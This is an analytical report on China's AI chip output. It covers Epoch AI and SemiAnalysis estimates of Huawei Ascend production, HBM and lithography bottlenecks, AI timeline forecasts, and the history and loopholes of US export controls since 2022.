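China has some relevant experience because the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, though memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects. Many of the foreign tools China needs are also outside the export controls. Huawei plans to practice on several generations of phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions, before folding its first AI chip, the Ascend 990, due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked AI processors in 2028, with transistors from TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

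## Models and forecasts of China's AI chip output

Teardowns prove that SMIC's processes work, but they cannot show how many AI processors China can make with them. Analysts estimate that number from the supply of parts. A processor needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of these limits the number of finished units. If packaging is not the limit, the estimate takes two steps:

units = the smaller of (good logic dies / dies per processor) and (usable memory / memory per processor)

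compute = units × performance per unit

China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which puts it in roughly the position of a company that has 2 million good logic dies and 48 million gigabytes (GB) of memory. If each processor needs two dies and 96 GB, the company has enough dies for a million processors but enough memory for only 500,000. Half its dies go into storage, and another logic fab would not increase its output.

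### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built a model of this kind for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend processors, the total that four separate supplies of memory would support. The H100-equivalents in the last column are calculated from Epoch's figures for total output and the speed of the Ascend 950.

| Processor | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
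|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The two versions of the 950 use the same logic dies and differ in their memory. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where memory speed matters less, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

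Epoch AI converts units into H100-equivalents by dividing each processor's speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) by the H100's. Huawei's 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C does not natively support FP8, so the comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic and gives about 0.79. The newer chip scores lower largely because its dies are much smaller.

Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million processors in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is four times as many processors as Huawei will make, and Nvidia's are almost seven times as fast. The combined computing power of Huawei's processors is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's error ranges.

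The unit counts look reliable. Epoch AI estimated 800,000 Ascend processors for 2025. In September 2025, the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000. The market research firm IDC later counted shipments of 812,000, according to 张. The first two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

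Actual performance is harder to estimate. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, and Nvidia's better software helps its customers get closer to that peak. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia's chips.

Huawei's output is also only part of China's supply. IDC counted about 4 million AI processors shipped in China in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia. The 4% figure therefore compares two producers, and China has considerably more compute than its own factories provide.

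### Output with Chinese memory alone

Because stockpiles run out and governments can crack down on smuggling, Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. The main input is SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the estimate, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei.

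Two timing corrections cut the estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. First, CXMT was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, so its average for 2026 is far below the 30,000 a month it reaches in December. Second, a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished processor.

On these assumptions Huawei makes about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's share stays around 1%. Epoch AI splits the gap into factors that multiply:

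compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per GB of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The gap in usable HBM depends on the number of wafers and the share that becomes working memory. It narrows quickly because China's production starts from almost nothing. The gap in compute per GB widens as Nvidia's processors get faster. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would trail it in compute by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and 9 in 2028.

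Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main problem is shifting from memory supply to chip performance. This is broadly right, but compute per GB of memory is partly a design choice. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte, which would suit some uses but require more of SMIC's capacity. When models generate long answers, memory bandwidth is often a better measure than arithmetic performance, and by that measure Huawei's output reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

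If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its gap with Nvidia stays above 20× even at the extremes of the error ranges, so Huawei's share stays below 5% through 2028. Much of the uncertainty for 2028 is about how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra processor will have. It could be anywhere from 192 GB to 1,000 GB, and the central estimate assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia chose 512 GB and kept the same speed, its HBM supply would be enough for only half as many processors, and the gap would fall from about 100× to about 50×.

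Error ranges like these do not cover design changes. An earlier forecast correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck but underestimated how far Huawei could work around it by changing its design. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend processors in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million processors in total unless it got more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of the company's estimated output for 2026.

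### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT's production problems suggest that even 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM may be too many for 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping HBM but did not name its source. If Chinese memory for the 950DT did not arrive in 2026, Huawei's total output would be 14% below the estimate.

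Two sources told Reuters in October that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, which brings in most HBM revenue today, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable. At SK hynix, around 70% are usable. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) adds that CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation in tests and would cost more than foreign products. Huawei and three Chinese rivals had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could begin in 2027.

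Such low yields can improve quickly because small losses in each layer of a memory stack compound. Suppose an eight-layer stack works only if every layer and its connections work, and each layer succeeds with probability p. The stack yield is then p⁸. A layer success rate of 84% gives a stack yield of 25%, and 96% gives 72%. CXMT could thus nearly triple its output from the same wafers by cutting each layer's failure rate by three-quarters. At 84% per layer, only about one in eight 12-layer stacks would work.

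CXMT also has many more wafers than it uses for HBM. On SemiAnalysis's figures, HBM takes about 9% of its capacity in 2026 and 20% in 2028. Those shares imply a total capacity of about 500,000 wafers a month in 2028. Patel and colleagues had expected 490,000 in 2030, so CXMT's expansion is now forecast to happen about two years sooner. Wang (2026) points out in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the current shortage of ordinary memory gives CXMT more money to expand into HBM, but the shortage also makes ordinary memory more profitable to produce. The Chinese government could order CXMT to shift wafers to HBM anyway, though the company would need more equipment for drilling and stacking the chips.

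### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI extended the calculation to 2030 with generous assumptions. In its scenario, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above another estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. It assumes that the chip has 384 GB of memory and is eight times as fast as the 950, because Huawei plans to double performance with each generation.

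In one Epoch AI scenario, China makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or roughly 3 million to 4.5 million processors. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead of 2 million, the range falls to about 8 million to 13 million. Unlike the ranges for 2026 to 2028, the 12–18 million range is not an error range.

How worrying this case is depends on the aim of the controls. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, so the controls would have helped preserve a lead. But Huawei would make at least half as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia made in 2026, so a policy meant to deny China the compute behind the AI systems of 2026 would have failed.

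### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2026, after Epoch AI had published its study, Huawei brought forward the release of its next generation of AI chips. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026). The 960DT performs 4 petaFLOPS (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026).

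This weakens one of Epoch AI's predictions. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7× to 17.5× in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2. Against the 960DT, the ratio is about 9×. The 960PR may be faster still. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its 4-bit speed is twice what observers had expected. If they had expected 4 petaFLOPS, the 960PR would reach 8 petaFLOPS in 2027, the speed that the roadmap assigned to the 970 in late 2028.

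The prediction about total output holds up better, because faster chips do not increase the supply of memory. The 960DT has 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), so the HBM for 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Each 960DT is twice as fast, but while HBM is the bottleneck, moving to it sooner would still reduce Huawei's total compute on paper by a third, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to about 80,000. Huawei may still prefer fewer, larger chips, because they need less communication with one another.

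Better communication between chips could matter more than the new dates. Huawei says its new way of linking processors raises the share of peak speed that a 100,000-chip cluster achieves in training from 20% to 35%, 李 reports. That would raise real output by 75% without any new chips, while the count of H100-equivalents would stay the same. Customers have not yet confirmed Huawei's claim.

Huawei's shipment record is also mixed. The company has delivered more than 1,000 large linked systems to more than 370 customers, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), but it did not say how many chips they contain. At the same event, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

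### Dies, wafers and processors

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave a more alarming account of Chinese production. Fedasiuk and Torres argued that the DUV machines already in China can print millions of advanced logic dies a year. By their estimate, Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone. Running day and night at 275 wafers an hour, each machine could make 2.4 million exposures a year, for a total of 216 million. At 80 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 2.7 million 7 nm wafers a year.

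Patel and colleagues gave a much lower figure for SMIC. They expected its capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year, and 80,000 a month in 2027. Their figure covers only one company's advanced production lines, while the higher figure is a ceiling that could be reached only if the machines never stopped and worked only on advanced logic. In practice, many of the machines make older chips or memory, and a fab also needs enough etching and deposition tools to keep up with them.

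Dies and processors are also easy to confuse. Fedasiuk and Torres expected the Chinese fleet to be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei puts two dies in each processor, so that is enough for 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch AI's supposedly more cautious estimate. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line and about 600,000 finished processors of one model, the 910C. Fedasiuk and Torres also put China's chip production at 1% to 2% of the capacity of the US-led industry, a gap of the same order as the one Epoch AI found.

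Analysts disagree about what limits China's output. Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic fabrication the most important bottleneck, whereas Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis point to HBM. The number of wafers needed supports the view that HBM is the limit. A wafer fits about 143 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and about 50 of them work at the example yield of 35%. At that yield, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's expected advanced capacity. Even at a 20% yield, they would need only about 10%. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

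If memory became plentiful, logic could become the bottleneck again. The optimistic output for 2030 would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month at the Ascend 950's speed per unit of area and the same 35% yield. That is at least as much as SMIC's expected capacity in 2027, which also has to serve phone makers and other customers. Denser processes and better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but Epoch AI did not check in its 2030 calculation whether SMIC could supply them.

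Imported lithography machines could probably handle even this output. An immersion machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can support about 2,800 wafer starts a month if each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. About 30 to 45 machines would be enough, fewer than China bought in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres are right that the existing machines are a serious gap in the controls. They add that the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides. Foreign governments could therefore still disrupt the output until Chinese lithography machines could replace the imported ones.

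### When China could make its own lithography machines

The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate. It sets two milestones, both of which require large-scale commercial use, not just a prototype that prints a few working chips. The first is the use of Chinese immersion DUV machines to make 7 nm chips, and the second is the use of Chinese EUV machines to make chips at 5 nm or better.

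ASML's history shows how long it can take to turn a prototype into a product. An American consortium began industrial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined it two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a fuller prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put EUV into commercial use in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020, 23 years after industrial development began. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep the work going.

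The AI Futures Project used this history in two ways. One method measures how long the whole industry took to reach a milestone and adds that time to the start date of China's effort. The other matches today's Chinese prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to get from that machine to the milestone.

| Milestone | Time taken by ASML or its industry | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
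|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm | 30 years from the first DUV research tool | 2002, founding of SMEE | 2032 |
| DUV for 7 nm | 27 years from ASML's first DUV machine | 2011, SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm | 8 to 11 years from a 2007-level machine | 2025 prototype | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 23 years from the 1997 consortium | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 or 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 12 to 14 years from a demonstration machine | 2025 prototype | 2037–2039 |

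The AI Futures Project starts from estimates of the mid-2030s for Chinese DUV lithography and the late 2030s for EUV, then gives reasons China could get there sooner. Chinese engineers can avoid ASML's dead ends, such as its use of xenon to make EUV light before it switched to tin. China can also hire ASML's former staff and take apart its machines, and state hackers can steal its secrets. The government will pay to develop parts that no company would find profitable, and a $48 billion state investment fund has named lithography as a target.

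Other facts suggest a longer wait. ASML learned from the world's best chipmakers, while Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. SMEE built a prototype machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost no such machines since. China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and photoresist are less experienced than ASML's, and a single missing part can delay the whole machine.

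The method's weakness is that it relies on one company's history, which reflects demand as well as technical difficulty. The industry took 30 years to go from its first DUV tool to 7 nm partly because nobody needed 7 nm chips sooner. Each generation had to find paying customers before the next one began. China wants 7 nm production now, so the industry-wide DUV dates are probably too late. This objection applies less to EUV, because chipmakers wanted it years before ASML could supply it.

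Competing estimates often use different milestones. The AI Futures Project cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so his prediction is compatible with commercial EUV in the late 2030s. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If that gap persisted, China would match TSMC's 2020 EUV production between 2030 and 2035, several years earlier than the AI Futures Project's dates. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives proposed completing a trial 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment under the five-year plan ending in 2030. James's date of 2038 for the first viable 7 nm scanner is at the late end of the range.

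Few of these forecasts are old enough to check. Chinese announcements have a poor record. In December 2023, for example, an SMEE shareholder claimed that SMEE had a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. But recent progress has been faster than expected. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and the AI Futures Project thought its machine would be comparable to one ASML shipped in 2009. Aishengna, which absorbed a team from Yuliangsheng, reportedly began production in July 2026. If its machine is as good as ASML's 2009 machine, the same method now gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than before. The important evidence will be how many wafers SMIC processes with these machines.

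### Whether AI could shorten the path

All these forecasts draw on work that human engineers did without much help from AI. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. Later systems might simulate experiments, run automated laboratories and plan research. But much of the remaining work is physical. Engineers have to polish mirrors, wait for parts to wear out and process wafers to see what goes wrong.

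The physical work limits how much time AI can save. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before,

time needed = original time × (1 − f + f/k)

These estimates assume that the project would take 11 years without AI speeding it up, from 2026 to the earliest EUV date of 2037. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the project takes about six years and finishes around 2032. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another half a year. If AI instead does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes about three years. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how much of the work is limited to the speed of physical experiments, and nobody has measured that for lithography.

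Chinese engineers would also need access to such AI, and compute controls might delay that access. ASML's engineers would have it too and could keep improving their machines. AI could therefore help China build its own EUV machines sooner without closing the gap with ASML. That would be a serious failure if the aim is to deny China the capability, but it might change little if the aim is to preserve a lead.

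### How long control would have to last

Whether a bottleneck lasts long enough depends on when the most consequential AI arrives. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters who wrote it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

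If these forecasts are right, Chinese lithography machines will arrive too late to affect which side develops advanced AI first. That will depend on how much compute each side has installed by about 2028, when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will still limit China's output and Huawei will make at most a few percent of what Nvidia makes. Chips that China imports, smuggles or rents abroad would then threaten the US lead more than a new Chinese foundry would.

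Denying China a capability is much harder, even over so short a period. If 20,000 H100s need 195 days for 10²⁶ operations, as assumed earlier, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could do the same work in about six weeks, though Ascend clusters would probably take longer because their software is weaker. Still, Chinese chip production can already support a training run of that size, and the controls can only limit how many such runs China can carry out and how widely it can use the results.

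Controls might still be needed after very capable AI arrives. If the aim is to build such AI first and then negotiate from strength, they may have to last only two or three years. If the fear is that a rival could use it to build weapons or run large cyberattacks, the danger begins once the AI exists, so controls would have to continue even as algorithmic progress makes it cheaper to train. In the 2030s, they would also have to work despite plentiful Chinese memory and, eventually, Chinese lithography machines.

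The forecasts can change quickly. Before the November update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace top researchers would arrive before 2029. If it arrived in 2032, controls on HBM would probably be much weaker, and foreign governments' leverage would come mostly from servicing the lithography machines already in China. Strict controls now benefit the West most if very capable AI is close. If it is ten years away, they give China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers and enough time to do it.

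## The record of export controls since 2022

Forecasts of China's chip output assume that foreign governments will keep using their leverage. Since October 2022, the United States has several times suspended or withdrawn controls while the industrial barriers they relied on remained. It has imposed others so late that Chinese companies could stock up first.

### What governments restricted and later allowed

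The United States was already restricting some Chinese chipmakers before 2022. In 2019 it persuaded the Netherlands to cancel a license to sell EUV equipment to SMIC, according to Gregory Allen's late 2024 paper for CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In December 2020 the United States stopped SMIC from buying tools needed only for chips at 10 nm and below.

The rules of October 7, 2022 applied to all of China rather than to named companies. They restricted AI processors and the tools for making advanced memory chips and logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese fabs make such chips.

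| Date | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US limits on AI processors and advanced tools | Tightened in October 2023 |
| July 2023 to January 2024 | Japanese and Dutch controls on advanced tools | In force, with gaps compared with US rules |
| December 2024 | US controls on HBM for China | In force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
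| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Sales allowed again after three months |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for Nvidia's H200 | Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licenses for five more countries | In force since November 19 |

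The first American rule on lithography contained a mistake that exempted the best DUV machines. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, explains that the rule covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, but calculated feature size using a k₁ of 0.35 in the Rayleigh criterion. For an immersion machine, that gives 0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35, or 50 nm, so the rule did not cover it, although in practice it could print 38 nm features.

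In June 2023 the Dutch government announced a better test, based on how accurately a machine aligns one layer with another, and restricted immersion machines with an error of 1.5 nm or less. The American revision of October 2023 raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which also covered older ASML models. Japan's controls began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones took full effect at the start of 2024, so Chinese fabs had months of warning. Fuller describes a surge in their imports in the third quarter of 2023.

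The first limits on processors applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. The Commerce Department later said these versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that reposts think-tank reports. The October 2023 update restricted these versions too, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to stay within the new limits. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again.

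In January 2026 the US government went further and made it possible to sell China the H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. The legal basis was *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

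Beijing then blocked most of the deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described shipments in July as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese government began to admit H200s case by case in August. Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of those chips to stay outside the mainland.

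Ten such allowances would total a million H200s, with more computing power than all the processors Huawei is expected to make in 2026. By November, AsiaOne reports, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. For most of the year, Chinese import policy limited the supply of H200s more than American export policy did.

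### Leakage, stockpiles and rented computing

Huawei built many of its recent AI processors from foreign parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, in breach of US rules. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that is 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, so a 50% yield would give 2 million good dies, enough for a million processors. Those processors would equal about 790,000 H100s, nearly as much as Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

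Most of the memory came from a legal stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimated that China bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could equip about 1.6 million of them, nearly seven times the number of processors that Chinese-made HBM is expected to support in 2026. The United States restricted AI processors in 2022 but did not restrict their memory until two years later, which gave Huawei time to prepare.

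Chinese fabs stocked up on tools in the same way. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of the equipment bought in China, according to Allen. If these toolmakers sold almost everything at home, buyers in China bought about a third of the world's chipmaking equipment by value that year. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests some of it was not yet installed.

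Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centers. US Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). His bill to close this gap has passed the House.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At an assumed $40,000 per H100-equivalent, $12 billion would buy 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The reports do not establish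 how much of the equipment, if any, went to China.

The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. ABC News reports that Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

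A government that controls a data center's supply of chips can press the owner to cut off a company that rents chips there, but it has no such leverage over chips smuggled into China. However, cutting off a company does not undo any training it has already done on rented chips, and it can copy the trained model home before it loses access.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to rented computing. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide each application case by case.

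The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's Rubin processor scores about 140,000, so about 86 of them reach the threshold.

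This limit is strict for training, since 760 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the 30% efficiency assumed earlier. Data centers that share work over a network count as one site. The limit matters less for running finished models, because that work needs fewer chips in any one place.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. An owner who starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license, even if the original export was legal. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

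Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt. BIS argues that they are less of a threat. But the same processors can train a language model, so enforcement will depend heavily on the records that data centers keep about their customers.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so American cloud companies can keep building there.

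Another part of the controls requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. Designers in certain countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. These rules make the TSMC case harder to repeat, but they came after Huawei had obtained the dies.

The rule replaces a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers for licensing AI chips and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new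 rule revives part of that plan 18 months later, for a handful of countries.

### Whether controls hasten self-sufficiency

Allen first answers the charge that export controls drive China toward self-sufficiency in chips by arguing that China was already pursuing it before the October 2022 rules. China adopted the goal in a 2006 science plan. A 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools, including domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

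Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells without American controls to spur it. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly after. The controls also took away foreign help. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could assist Chinese fabs with advanced production, and industry sources told Allen that some did contract research for those fabs.

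CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, accepts that localization is an old goal but argues that the controls removed an obstacle to it. For decades, Chinese companies had resisted government pressure to buy domestic chips and tools because foreign ones were better, but the fear of losing their foreign suppliers changed their minds.

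A simple calculation shows why fear can be enough. Let p be the chance that a fab loses its foreign supplier, L the loss it would then suffer, and C the extra cost of using a worse domestic tool now. Buying domestic pays when

p × L > C

If a cutoff would cost $1 billion and the domestic tool costs an extra $100 million, the fab should switch once it puts the risk of a cutoff above 10%. It may switch before any control applies to it. The memory maker YMTC did this in 2019, when it put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls covered YMTC at the time, but the United States had briefly cut off the telecom company ZTE the year before. By the same logic, relaxing a control does little to win customers back if they expect the control to return.

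Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich write in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that Chinese fabs also replace American tools with ones from third countries. They want the United States to limit further controls that its allies do not share. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that would benefit from this advice, paid for the study, so there is reason to check its claims against market data.

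| Market in China | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tools, all types | 10–15% before the controls | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 |
| Chinese deposition tools, foundry purchases | 8.5% in 2020 | 25% in January–October 2022 |
| American chip-design software | About 90% around 2019 | Nearly 70% in 2025 |
| Chinese AI chips | No comparable figure | 50% projected for 2026 |

The first and last rows come from Shivakumar and colleagues, the second from Fuller and the third from The Republic of Agora. The rise to 35% beat the government's target of 30%, though Shivakumar and colleagues think it probably reflects tools for older chips. Domestic production met only about 30% of Chinese demand for chips of all kinds in 2025, below the official target of 70%.

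Chinese deposition tools tripled their share before the October 2022 rules could have had much effect, but after the United States had restricted Huawei and SMIC. The increase can therefore be counted as a response to the controls only if they are dated from 2018 or 2019 rather than 2022. Allen's figure of 9.6% for all tools in 2023 (another estimate was 15%) suggests that little changed in the first year of the broader controls.

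Stockpiling also distorts the later shares. If Chinese fabs bought foreign tools early and then cut back, the domestic share would rise even if Chinese toolmakers sold no more than before. A 38% fall in foreign sales would raise that share from 25% to 35%. The widely reported estimate that Chinese toolmakers won almost half of all orders in early 2023 has other problems. It counted machines instead of their value and left out most of the advanced fabs.

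Fuller blames the way officials applied the controls. A source close to the toolmakers told him that BIS had approved many licenses that its own technical limits should have ruled out. He calls SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 Pro a direct result. That goes too far, because SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in July 2022, but loose licensing may well explain how it made so many of them.

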